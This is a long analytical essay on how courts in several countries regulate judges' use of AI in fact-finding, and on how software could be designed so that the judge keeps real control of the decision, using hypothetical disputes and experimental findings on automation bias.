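Courts in several countries have started to write rules for judges who use AI. Almost all the rules reserve the decision for a person, but they differ on whether the judge may first ask AI what the evidence shows.

In *Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, a South African judge used ChatGPT to compare a car buyer's payment records with the bank's ledger. The bank wanted to repossess the buyer's Mercedes because he, Masina, was R98,204.30 behind. Masina replied that he had paid manually after a debit order stopped, and that the bank had never credited those payments. The judge disclosed the use of ChatGPT in the judgment and reported having checked the result. The judge found that the bank had credited the payments, and Masina had to return the car.

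This was a disputed question of fact, but it was easier to settle than what Ben meant by "sort it out", because anyone with both sets of records can redo the matching. No official policy covered it. According to ITWeb, a South African technology news site, a judges' conference in July 2026 told a committee to finalise a draft AI policy with clear lists of permitted and prohibited uses. The judges were still working on the policy later in the year, after concerns about governance and data security.

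Until they finish, the nearest thing to a rule is a distinction Judge Ingrid Opperman drew in another case, *FJL v TGO*. She accepted AI as an assistant but not as a decision-maker "or verifier of last instance". The matching in Masina's case meets that test if the judge's check was thorough, but Masina could not tell whether it was. If he first learned about ChatGPT from the judgment, he could respond only by appealing. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst, suggests that judges who use AI on disputed evidence should record what they gave the system, what it produced, which model they used and how they checked the output.

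### Quebec: description but no analysis

The strictest rules are in *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, joint guidelines that Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts released in September 2026. Under these guidelines, judges should not use generative AI, including large language models, to analyse facts, weigh evidence, assess credibility, decide the outcome or draft the reasons. They also should not use it to look for outside information that might influence the decision and that the parties have had no chance to debate.

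The courts call these uses "not recommended", and their press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, 2026), describes the whole document as recommendations. But one clause forbids judges to use AI if the purpose or effect would be to interpret disputed facts, judge their relevance, assess credibility, determine the outcome or word the reasons. The guidelines contain no penalty for judges who break this rule.

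A judge may still have a tool find information in a document she gives it, put events she has already identified in date order, or write a purely descriptive summary of testimony. The summary may restate who said what, and in what order, as long as she can trace it to the source. Only she may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible. In Anna's case, the judge could ask the tool for every message that mentions money, but could not ask it whether Clara and David contradict each other.

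This line is hard to draw because any summary leaves out some of the testimony, and a tool that omits a remark has in effect treated it as irrelevant. The rule on chronologies avoids the problem because the judge has to choose the events before the tool arranges them.

The judge must check everything the tool produces against her notes, the recording, the transcript or the original document. An optional questionnaire also asks whether she did her own analysis before consulting the tool, whether she kept a record of that analysis, and whether public confidence would survive if her use of AI became known. The guidelines don't require her to tell the parties. They call for rigorous evaluation of any tool meant to assist judges, but place no duties on the companies that make the tools.

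Events in the province help explain the caution. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec decision cited case law that did not exist. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, says this added to the courts' sense of urgency. In April the Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on invented precedents. Judge Martin Sheehan held that the arbitrator could not delegate his authority to a third party, much less to a language model, according to The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*.

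### The complaint that Quebec only prohibits

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law easier to use, agrees that judges should not delegate decisions. But in *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), he argues that the guidelines give judges almost no help in using AI well. He thinks judges will either abstain whenever they are unsure, as the guidelines recommend, or conclude that they cannot use AI at all.

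The guidelines do list permitted uses, so the complaint is too broad as he puts it, but it is stronger when applied to a pending case. Judges may not give a tool confidential or identifiable data, notes on a current file or draft judgments. The courts advise against submitting recordings until they have evaluated a tool for that purpose. Judges must first check documents from the parties for hidden instructions to the software, and Shniger points out that the guidelines do not explain how. Even according to the questionnaire, very little material about a judge's deliberations is safe to submit. A judge who wanted a summary of Clara's testimony, which is a permitted use, would probably have no permitted way to submit the testimony.

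Shniger also argues that a ban on anything beyond description wastes AI's main strength, which is finding inconsistencies. Goldstuck's position is closer to Shniger's. He considers it routine work to find an earlier statement that conflicts with testimony, but leaves the judge to decide whether the witness is credible. However, two statements often conflict only on one reading of them. "He mentioned the loan" and "he never said he'd pay her back" are consistent if Ben was talking about another loan, so a tool that reports a contradiction there has interpreted the evidence.

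Some of the courts' reasons for strictness are practical and could change. No secure tool is authorised in all four courts, and the workings of commercial tools are largely opaque. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) reports that about 20 Superior Court judges were allowed to try AI in a closed environment for research, translation and draft judgments, but not for deciding cases. The courts promise to review the guidelines as tools and experience develop.

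The other reason is that judging is an exclusively human act that involves deliberation, dignity and moral responsibility. A secure tool would make it easier to submit Clara's testimony but would not answer this objection. Quebec's ban on analysing disputed facts could therefore remain after the practical problems are solved, while most of its data rules might not.

### England and Wales: help that must not displace the judge

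The New Law Journal reports that judges in England and Wales already have two secure AI systems, including a version of Microsoft Copilot available to all of them. Their rules are also looser. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued on 9 October, commits judges to a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports their decisions without replacing them.

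AI tools may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion, according to the statement quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). Scottish Legal News's *England* also lists the assessment of evidence among the things AI may not displace. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output she uses in her work, and remains fully accountable.

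The important word is "displace". Anna's judge may not let Copilot decide whether Clara is reliable. But if she asks it how Clara's account fits the restaurant bill, checks the answer and then makes up her own mind, she has arguably only had help. The statement's published safeguards give no test for telling help from displacement, so the rule depends on the judge's own account of what she did. The Wisconsin court's distinction between considering a risk score and relying on it also depended on the judge's own account. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges have already run pilots on summaries, chronologies and document analysis.

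The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's earlier *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) does more to protect fact-finding. It says judges must always read the underlying documents, because AI "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". This lets them catch a summary's omissions as well as its mistakes. The guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI and advises against using it for legal research and legal analysis, but it puts the analysis of disputed facts in neither category.

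Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, has in effect offered a narrower test. When he had ChatGPT write part of a judgment in 2023, he explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. A judge who asks a tool what happened between Anna and Ben does not yet know the answer. Under Birss's test, she could use AI to tidy up findings she has already made, which is closer to how he now uses it. He has it look for internal inconsistencies in his judgments, and doesn't always agree with its results. Quebec's judges are advised not to submit their draft judgments to AI at all.

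English rules also let judges use only approved products, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to business standards and have no web access. A steering group chaired by Birss examines legal, ethical, operational and security questions before a new product or use can go ahead. These published requirements mostly protect confidentiality. Meeting them would not show, for example, whether a tool favours whichever party's evidence comes last, unless the steering group chose to test for that.

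Judges do not generally have to tell the parties how they prepared a judgment, including whether they used AI. Witnesses may soon face a stricter rule. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts, recommended that witnesses of fact certify that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements (Gowling WLG, *AI In Court*, 2026). The Council's review did not cover judges. If the proposal becomes a rule, Clara would have to certify this about her statement, but the judge could read an AI summary of it without telling the parties.

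### Where other courts draw the line

Several courts focus their limits on the final stage of a case, when judges make decisions and write orders or reasons. India's Gujarat High Court prohibits using AI to draft orders or in sentencing but permits it for research and drafting support, according to Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes guidelines in which the Supreme Court of the Australian state of Victoria says it does not currently use AI to make decisions or prepare reasons.

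Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, gave a reason for such limits in an October 2026 speech, saying that AI's role should shrink as it gets closer to exercising judgment. Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026) summarises his view that the case for AI is strongest in acquiring information, weaker in analysing it or proposing outcomes, and weakest in writing reasons. Buocz's objection to the AI Librarian applies even to acquiring information. Menon also warned of "hidden institutional delegation", so he did not regard a tool as safe merely because it works early in the process.

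### Europe puts duties on the maker

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. It classes as high-risk those meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A judge may use such a system to analyse disputed facts, but its maker must manage risks, control the quality of the data, keep technical records and test for accuracy. The maker must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, resist automation bias, and ignore or override the result. The court, as the user, must assign competent people to oversee it, a task that Banks considers too big for the judges alone.

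A recital, an explanatory passage that imposes no duty by itself, adds that AI may support judges but final decision-making must remain human. The Act leaves out purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments.

A further exception covers narrow procedural or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence a decision. The maker of a chronology tool might claim it because putting messages in date order sounds preparatory, but omitting a message could decide a case. The exception therefore depends on makers correctly predicting which tasks influence judges, and they have a commercial reason to predict that theirs will not.

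The use of ChatGPT in the Masina case would raise another difficulty under the Act, because its maker did not build it for courts. A user who uses a system for a high-risk purpose can take on the maker's duties. A court that officially adopted a general chatbot to reconcile evidence might therefore have to produce technical records it does not have.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category of system. Until then, European judges have mostly non-binding guidance. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, published guidelines on generative AI for courts in December 2025. They recommend guaranteed access to a human judge and transparency whenever courts use AI in drafting decisions, and they treat AI output as never binding. They also recommend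 that the public authority running the courts' technology have exclusive control of the data and infrastructure, which would reduce the influence of private companies.

### China and Colombia

China's Supreme People's Court said in its December 2022 opinions on judicial AI that AI may never make a decision in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI results are only for reference, the judge bears responsibility, and users may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time. The court also promotes tools that guide and review evidence, suggest similar cases and help write judgments, uses that Quebec's courts would largely reject.

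Under the opinions, builders should also make the stages of a system, including how it reaches its suggestions, open to review in a way that officials can explain, test and verify. On paper, this goes further than the rules in Quebec or England. But a judge's right to decline the system's help means less if she must justify each departure from an alert to her superiors, as Luo found in some courts.

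In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT. A family wanted a health insurer to waive fees for the treatment of an autistic child. A judge in Cartagena ruled in the child's favour in 2023 and included ChatGPT's answers to legal questions in the judgment. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before he consulted the chatbot. It insisted that AI must not replace human reasoning and that judges must be open about using it and verify what it produces. It also told the body that administers the courts to issue guidance.

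The Colombian ruling suggests a test based on timing, which is easier to apply than one based on influence. If Anna's judge writes down her findings before she asks a tool to criticise them, anyone can later compare them with her final version. Without such a record, only she knows whether her findings came first. Quebec's optional questionnaire asks judges to keep one. The test would not have helped in the Masina case, where the judge needed the reconciliation to make the finding.

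| Rules | May AI analyse disputed facts? | Who must check? | What do the rules ask of the tool or its maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 2026 | No, only describe them | The judge, against the source | No duties on makers; evaluation before any official use |
| England and Wales, 2025–26 | It may help but not displace the judge | The judge, who must also read the documents | Approval, UK data storage, no web access |
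| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, as a high-risk use | People the court assigns | Testing, records and design for human oversight |
| China, 2022 | Yes, for reference only | The judge | Systems that officials can explain, test and verify |
| Colombia, 2024 | Not in place of the judge | The judge, openly | No direct duties on makers |
| South Africa, 2026 | No final policy | The judge, under case law | Nothing yet |

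### American rulemaking stalls

In the United States, the main federal effort concerns evidence that the parties submit. In August 2025 the judiciary published draft Rule 707 for public comment. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to pass the reliability test for expert testimony. If Anna wanted to submit a program's estimate that Clara was telling the truth, she would have to show that it rested on enough data and reliable methods.

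Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project, which has stalled over worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and how to define AI. The definition is an obstacle because a rule that covers every automatic result could require a hearing over a breathalyser, while a narrow rule could soon be out of date.

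Even if the judiciary adopted the draft, it would not cover a judge who uses AI in her own office. State courts have begun to fill that gap. *A Code of Artificial Conduct* describes an interim policy that New York's courts adopted in October 2025. Judges and staff may use only approved programs, including Copilot and ChatGPT, must review all output, and may not treat AI as a substitute for human judgment. They may not enter confidential information into a public AI platform. Oddly, under the federal draft a party who offered an AI summary of the evidence without an expert would have to prove that the tool was reliable, while a New York judge could read the same summary in private as long as she reviewed it.

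## How can a system be designed to leave the judge a real decision?

New York's judges must review whatever an approved program produces, but how much their review achieves depends partly on what the program shows them. If the screen shows a finished finding above a button marked "Confirm", the judge has little to review, but if it shows the evidence on both sides, she has to make up her own mind. Researchers have tested several ways of arranging the screen, though rarely with judges, and a few judges have described what they would want.

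### What judges in the United Kingdom want

*Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on three one-hour discussions with 12 serving UK judges. Five sat on the Supreme Court, five in the High Court, one in the Court of Appeal and one in a county court. The researchers asked the judges how they currently worked, which tasks needed a person and which AI might take over.

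All the judges agreed that some cases come with more documents than anyone can read. They hoped software could find the relevant ones, summarise them and remind a judge of points she had overlooked. One wanted a research tool that cross-references every result, so a judge can see at once that the source is genuine. Another said that three-quarters of an English judgment only sets out the facts, the law and the arguments, and wanted AI to write that part. A third wanted a short summary with a suggestion of the right answer.

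The judges were most reluctant to delegate fact-finding in the court that hears a case first. One said that the facts may depend on who is telling the truth, so a judge could not rely on AI to set them out. A judge who mostly hears such cases put fact-finding "very much on the human side of the boundary". Judges also resisted AI decisions about prison or about taking children into care, and one thought people would insist on a human there even if AI did it better. By contrast, a £500 dispute over a second-hand car could go to a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool.

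Anna's claim falls on both sides of this division. The sum is small, but the answer depends on what Ben meant and whether Clara is reliable. Some of the help the judges wanted, such as a summary or a suggested answer, would also do part of the fact-finding they wanted to keep. One judge warned that someone who relies on AI's account of the case papers may miss things that don't fit, which they would come across by browsing the papers themselves. Another had tried Copilot on a group of documents and would not trust it to summarise anything unfamiliar.

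The discussions involved only twelve people, nearly half of them from the country's highest court, so the group cannot represent a profession in which most fact-finding happens in much lower courts. The participants' opinions also reflect the tools they had tried by early 2025. The discussions are therefore more useful for finding design ideas than for measuring judicial opinion.

*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter by the same researchers, uses the same 12 judges, so it is not a second study. It adds two comments that the researchers originally left out. One judge objected that a system that predicts outcomes is not reasoning its way to a judgment. Another warned that lawyers take a substantial pay cut to join the High Court, and that fewer will do so if the work stops being interesting. Judges who spent all day confirming a machine's findings would probably find the work less interesting.

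### A deposit dispute on two screens

Suppose Farah rented a flat from Greg and paid a deposit of €1,200. When she moved out, Greg kept €500 for a burn on the kitchen worktop and €400 for mould in the bathroom. Farah wants both sums back because she says the burn was there when she moved in and a leaking pipe caused the mould. The file contains Greg's photographs, two repair bills, several hundred text messages and an inventory that Farah signed on her first day, which describes the kitchen as "good". The law requires Greg to prove that Farah caused the damage.

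In version A, the program reads the file and displays "Landlord's claim 82% proven. Confirm?" above a paragraph that cites the inventory and the photographs. If the judge clicks "No", a box opens where she must explain why. She cannot tell whether the 82% is the probability that Farah caused both kinds of damage or the average of 99% for the burn and 65% for the mould.

In version B, the work goes in four steps:

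1. The program lists the disputed facts, and the judge can change the list. Here it asks whether the burn was there when Farah moved in and what caused the mould.
2. Under each question, the program sets out the evidence for Greg's account and for Farah's. Each item opens the original document. The program also notes what the file lacks, such as photographs from the day Farah moved in.
3. After the hearing, the judge writes a provisional finding on each question, with a short reason.
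4. Only then does the program list the documents she has not opened. One has the dull label "Tenant's messages, first month".

### Whole tasks and shared ones

Once the judge has decided who caused the damage, a program can work out what Greg owes on its own, just as it can handle transcription. It can't choose the evidence alone, and version B is meant to keep the program's part in that choice visible.

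The list of disputed facts needs the most care. Contini (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Humans, Law and Technology Interactions* that a law can be interpreted in several ways, but software comes with one interpretation "pre-packed", and users can do only what its fields and buttons allow. England's online system for money claims, for example, limits how many characters a claimant can use to describe the case. If version B listed only two questions, the judge might never ask whether Greg had promised to repair the pipe.

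Letting the judge edit the list is a partial remedy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a data analysis experiment in which the software split the work into steps and assumptions that users could edit, and this made them better at checking and steering it. But the judge must already know enough about the case to notice a missing question, so she would have to read at least the parties' own statements before relying on the list.

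### Evidence for both sides instead of a score

The second step is based on an idea from Tim Miller, a computer scientist who calls the usual design "recommend and defend" because the program gives an answer and then explains why it is right. Miller proposes that it instead give evidence for and against each possible answer and leave the conclusion to the person. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) calls such tools "pre-conclusive" and argues that the usual explanations account for the machine's decision but don't help people make their own. Some doctors seem to agree. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites a study in which some intensive care and emergency physicians preferred a synthesis of the patient's information to a risk score that could challenge their authority.

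Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the difference on 290 people. Each puzzle showed 16 words, some of them misleading, and participants had to decide whether a particular theme was present. The software's answers, which GPT-4 had written in advance, were right 70% of the time. The researchers measured how much evidence people needed before they would say "yes", using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell true from false from their willingness to accept a claim. It needs two rates. *H* is the share of true claims that a person accepts, and *F* is the share of false claims that the person accepts:

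ability = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

threshold = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower threshold means the person accepts claims on less evidence.

| What participants saw | Fall in threshold, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | 0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation | 0.34 |
| A recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | 0.21 |
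| Evidence to explore, without a recommendation | 0.09 (could be chance) |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the change. In court, for example, a judge might accept 66 of 100 well-founded claims and 14 of 100 unfounded ones, which puts her threshold at about 0.34. If a program lowered that threshold to zero without changing her ability to tell the two kinds apart, she would accept 77 well-founded claims and 23 unfounded ones. She would decide 154 of the 200 cases correctly instead of 152, but nine more people who owed nothing would lose.

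Tools for exploring alternatives did not cancel the effect of a recommendation. Court software that displays a score and offers the evidence on another tab may therefore have much the same effect as version A. People who knew more about the task did it better, but the recommendation influenced them just as much.

The case for removing the recommendation is weaker than it looks in the table. Benk and Miller compared each group with the people who had no AI, and the gap between 0.19 and 0.09 could be due to chance. The evidence of a difference from the group given a recommendation with an explanation is much stronger, and that group is most like version A. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, with no one's money at stake, and those without a recommendation took longer.

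Showing both sides in columns of equal length also makes a one-sided dispute look balanced, and a program that has to fill both columns will do so even when one side has little evidence. If Farah has no evidence about the mould except her own statement, her column should contain only that.

### The judge's finding first

People give more weight to a figure they see early. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants saw a figure either before or after some background information, then estimated a quantity. On average, their estimates moved 51% of the way from the figure to the true value when the figure came first, and 68% when it came second. Suppose a fair price for Greg's worktop is €300 and the program displays €800. On these averages, a judge who saw the €800 first would settle on about €545, and one who read the evidence first would settle on about €460. The exact numbers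 are uncertain because the paper's averages imply a larger effect than the effect size it reports. The figure still seems to have influenced participants who saw it second.

Committing to an answer before seeing the program's should protect the judge better, but in one experiment it did not make pathologists independent of the program. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they first made their own estimates from tissue images, then saw the program's and moved on average 51% of the way towards it. If a judge first estimated the cost of removing the mould at €200 and the program suggested €400, the same movement would take her to about €300. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since splitting the difference makes sense when two estimates are equally reliable.

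Psychologists call measures like this cognitive forcing functions, because they force people to think before accepting an answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But in a task closer to a judge's work, it reports that three such measures did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants who assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The measures were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also describes earlier work in which the measures that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

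Version B therefore never gives a verdict, even after the judge has written hers. Farah's judge has only a list of unopened documents, so unlike the pathologists, she has no figure to move towards. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, so the argument for it is inferred from their results.

One of the UK judges said that people who search documents with an answer already in mind tend to find support for it, and that AI could avoid this because "the AI doesn't know what you think the answer is". That advantage disappears if the program reads the deciding judge's provisional finding before it searches. Version B only needs a record of which documents she has opened, so in the last step the program can search without being given her view.

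The judge may still become attached to a finding once she has written it down. Calling it provisional and keeping it short both help a little.

### Links that people open

People may not open the links if a system links every statement to its source, though this seems the easiest measure to defend and is the one the judges came closest to requesting. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people opened at least one of the links in an AI answer only 22% to 28% of the time. The links still made them less likely to accept wrong answers, possibly because the sources looked trustworthy. In the deposit case, the words "signed inventory" beside a link could have the same effect, even though the inventory is the document the judge most needs to read.

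Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to consider eight public claims each, with a language model's verdict, a certainty figure and two clickable source documents on the same screen. Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They used the documents less when the program also gave a written explanation, and people who trusted the system more relied more on the explanations. A fluent paragraph above the links in version A would therefore probably lead the judge to open fewer of them.

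An early trial of the same experiment may be even more relevant to courts. The researchers first asked people whether each claim was true and gave them unlimited time. People often read the documents and ignored the AI. To get them to pay attention to it, the researchers instead asked whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and set a five-minute limit. Only a handful of people took part, so the trial proves little by itself. But the two questions are much like the two versions of the deposit screen, and judges in busy courts are already short of time.

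Whatever the layout, links lead only to documents that the program has selected. The list of unopened documents in version B is meant to cover the rest. It would be useless in a case with 10,000 unopened pages, because the program would again have to select which ones to mention.

### Gaps and refusals

People find it hard to notice what is missing, and the test on Chinese civil judgments found a similar weakness in language models. A note that the file contains no photographs from Farah's first day reminds the judge that Greg has to prove when the burn appeared. Shanghai's 206 system shows that checks for missing evidence can work on a large scale, although its reports that a file is complete are much less useful.

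If the judge reacts to the note by asking Greg for photographs, she may be helping him prove his case. She can avoid this by showing the note to both sides and letting them respond. The program could also report gaps that don't matter, and a judge who has seen 20 of those will stop reading the notes.

When a tool declines to answer, the judge has no figure to be drawn towards. The staged hearing with an auditor suggests that declining some questions makes the remaining answers only a little better. Judges may also trust those answers too much, because they will assume that the tool declines whenever an answer is doubtful.

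A fixed refusal is easier to check than one that depends on the program's stated confidence. The designers could make version B refuse every question about whether Farah or Greg is honest, as Quebec's guidelines would require. The court could test this by asking the question in a hundred different ways. The judge would lose a second opinion on honesty, but lie-detection programs are too unreliable for that to matter much.

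### Making agreement as much work as disagreement

In version A, the judge has to explain herself only if she disagrees, like the Chinese judges who must justify a departure from an alert. For those judges, the trouble of departing (*c*, measured against the harm of a wrong judgment) raised the threshold for departing to (1 + *c*)/2. Adding some trouble for agreeing, *a*, lowers it again:

threshold for departing = (1 + *c* − *a*) / 2

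If agreeing with the system takes as much effort as departing from it, the threshold for departing returns to 50%. Removing both burdens would have the same effect, but the judge would then have no reason to think about either choice. Requiring a sentence of reasons for every finding, whichever side it favours, keeps the effort equal and gives an appeal court a record it can use.

Experiments offer some support for asking judges to write reasons. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites research in which people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong relied on it less than people who saw an ordinary explanation. But judges who write hundreds of these sentences will probably start to copy them, and a copied sentence doesn't show that the judge thought about the decision. The court would do better to ask for reasons only on the disputed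 facts.

Reasons won't protect a judge whose managers count how often she disagrees with the program. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed, the better judges seem to have overridden the algorithm because of facts it lacked. A court that marks judges down for departing from the program would discourage the departures it most needs. The court also needs to know about departures, since many in one kind of case may be the first sign that the program handles such cases badly. The people who test the program could receive records of departures without the judges' names, while the managers who write performance reviews receive none. Bad departures would then be found on appeal, like other mistakes.

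### What the parties can see

Farah and Greg can contest the program's work only if they know what it did. They could learn this from a log like the record Goldstuck suggests for South African judges, if it also listed the documents in the order the program received them. Farah could then point out that the program could not read her messages because it received them as photographs of a phone.

The judge's own steps are harder to share. If the parties could read her provisional finding, the losing party would appeal over every change between it and the judgment, and she would soon start writing noncommittal ones. The record of which documents she opened would be even more sensitive, because supervisors could use it to watch her, as Fan describes in China's courts. Yet the last step of version B cannot work without that record.

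One compromise is to give the parties the program's log and seal the judge's. An appeal court could open the judge's log if it had grounds to suspect that the judge had merely adopted the program's work. This would also preserve the evidence needed for Colombia's timing test. Managers would have no access, and the court would delete the record once the time for an appeal had passed.

### Where the judge's feelings can act

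Suppose Farah's judge uses version A and feels that something is wrong. Greg is a little too ready with his answers, and €900 seems a lot for an old worktop and some mould. In the program, she can act on that feeling only by clicking "No" and explaining why. She has nothing specific to write, so she will probably confirm. She is still free to ignore the program and hear the case without it, but that is more work and she has other cases waiting.

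In version B, the note about missing photographs leads the judge to ask Farah how she came to sign the inventory. Farah says Greg handed it to her at the door while the movers waited, and she did not want to annoy the man holding the keys. The judge can imagine signing in the same situation. Her empathy gives her a reason to trust the word "good" less, and she can state that reason in the judgment, where Greg can dispute it.

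The judge can also use her intuition. Greg describes the burn in detail but is vague about the bathroom, so on a hunch she asks whether he ever called a plumber. He admits on the record that he did, twice, but says that the pipe was dry by the autumn and the mould appeared in winter. Farah agrees, also on the record, that she dried her laundry in the bathroom with the window closed.

The judge provisionally finds for Greg on both questions. The way Farah signed the inventory makes it weaker evidence, but the judge thinks Farah would have complained about a burn if she had noticed one. Then the program lists the unopened messages from the first month. In one of them, Farah asks Greg about "a black patch next to the cooker", and he replies that she needn't worry about it. The judge lets both parties comment on the message and changes her finding on the burn.

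The judge still feels it is harsh to make Farah pay €400 for the mould. Because the findings are separate, she can see that her unease is about the sum, not who caused the mould. She checks the bill and finds that €150 of it was for repainting the hall. Her sense of justice has helped her find a mistake that the question "Claim proven?" would have hidden.

Version B also gives a judge's pity more ways to affect the decision. A judge who wanted Farah to win could add a question that favoured her or discount the inventory too readily. The written reasons for each finding make this easier to challenge than a click on "No", though the judge may leave pity out of them, as happened in the war crimes experiment.

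### Who should build the tool?

A court could buy version B, build it or do some of both. In *Designing AI for Courts*, Komoda (2023), an assistant judge in Japan, warns against leaving the work entirely to companies and gives examples from American government agencies. The contract for one AI product left the Department of Homeland Security unable to explain the product's failure rate. A company that built a classification tool for the patent office then advertised its inside experience to people applying for patents. The equivalent here would be a company that ran the deposit program and also sold landlords advice on how to write inventories.

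A contract can rule out some of this. The court could reserve the right to test the program, publish its error rates and keep an old version running until it has checked the new one. It could also forbid the company from selling what the company learns. But Contini argues that whoever owns the software can switch its functions on and off, and so becomes a co-owner of the judicial procedure. If the company removed the list of unopened documents in an update, every deposit case would change without a judge or legislator deciding on the change.

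Courts seldom have the engineers or the money to build everything themselves, and some of what they build will fail. Komoda proposes splitting the job: companies can secure the database and upgrade the computers, while the court's own experts design, update and maintain the tools that have to fit its work. Universities can also help, as they did when Brazil's supreme court built a system called VICTOR, and a prize competition may attract other developers for much less than a commercial contract would cost.

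Komoda also wants every judge and clerk who handles cases to have a say in the design, because a few senior officials cannot know where software would help. Komoda suggests six questions to start the discussion. Can AI help? What do the court and the public need? Is the task repetitive? Is it part of the legal judgment or a matter of procedure? Does it need a human touch, such as empathy? Does anyone have an idea for a solution? Calculating Farah's refund passes easily. Version A fails on judgment and human touch, even if deposit cases are repetitive. Version B is harder to classify, because choosing the evidence for each column is partly procedure and partly judgment, and the questions include no rule for mixed tasks.

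Komoda argues from examples and doesn't compare the results of tools that courts built with those they bought. A less encouraging example from elsewhere is the 206 system, which Shanghai's High Court helped to develop and which still makes it awkward for a judge to acquit. Involving a court's leadership is therefore not enough. Involving ordinary judges would not guarantee version B either, since at least one of the UK judges wanted a suggestion of the right answer. Judges might well design version A for themselves, especially with a backlog of cases. Contini's principle is that the more a program affects what judges do, the more judges need to take part in making it. They should include judges who dislike the idea, and tenants' and landlords' representatives could check the list of questions for things that a judge would not think of.

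### Does good design only hide the influence?

A critic could say that version A is more honest because everyone can see the 82% and Farah's lawyer can attack it. Version B influences the judge through the questions it lists, the documents it selects and the gaps it flags, yet she believes that she decided alone. Suppose its search finds typed documents more reliably than hurried text messages. Landlords produce more typed documents, so their columns will usually be fuller. A judge wouldn't notice this from one case, and lawyers would have no number to attack.

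Benk and Miller's results support part of this criticism, because the software changed people's thresholds but not their accuracy. But the largest shift they found came from a recommendation with an explanation, which is what version A provides, so the 82% is only the visible part of version A's influence. Version A also has to select documents to produce the number, so it has the same bias against text messages and gives the judge less chance to discover it.

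Courts can measure how much a tool still influences judges. One of the UK judges imagined giving AI help to a random half of judges and comparing how often the two groups' decisions led to appeals. Another objected that it would take 500 years to collect enough data. The objection has some force, because if appeal courts overturned 4% of decisions without the tool and 3% with it, a trial would need roughly 5,400 decisions in each group to detect the difference reliably. Mock cases with staged events are much quicker, because the researchers know what happened and can count wrongly accepted claims. To detect the earlier rise from 14% to 23%, each group would need to decide only about 300 unfounded claims.

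Such a trial should compare version A, version B and no program, and count the errors against landlords and tenants separately. The testers could also remove an important document from the program's selection and see how often judges still find it. If they rarely do, the critic is right that version B hides the program's influence, and the court should go back to giving judges the documents without a selection.

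A trial can measure how much the program sways decisions on average, but it can't show whether the program swayed the judge in Farah's case. If the program's search had missed her message and the judge had not opened the file from the first month, Farah would need the program's log to find out. She would also need to remember, three years later, that she had asked Greg about a mark beside the cooker.

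## How much time is saved if the judge must still check and decide?

Farah's judge has to do more in version B than in version A, which takes a single click. Courts adopt software largely to save time, so the case for careful design is weaker if the extra work takes up the time the software saves.

### The net saving on a chronology

Judge Rodriguez told Daniel Wu that his clerks would spend "30, 45 minutes, an hour" on a chronology that his tool produces instantaneously. That comparison leaves out the work that comes afterwards. A fuller sum is:

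net saving = time by hand − tool time − checking time − (chance of an error × time to repair it)

Suppose a clerk needs 45 minutes, the tool takes 2, checking takes 20, and one chronology in ten contains an error that takes an hour to put right. The net saving is 45 − 2 − 20 − (0.1 × 60) = 17 minutes. Apart from the 45 minutes, these figures are invented, and the answer changes quickly with them:

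| Change to the example | Net saving in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| The clerk would have needed an hour | 32 |
| The clerk would have needed 30 minutes | 2 |
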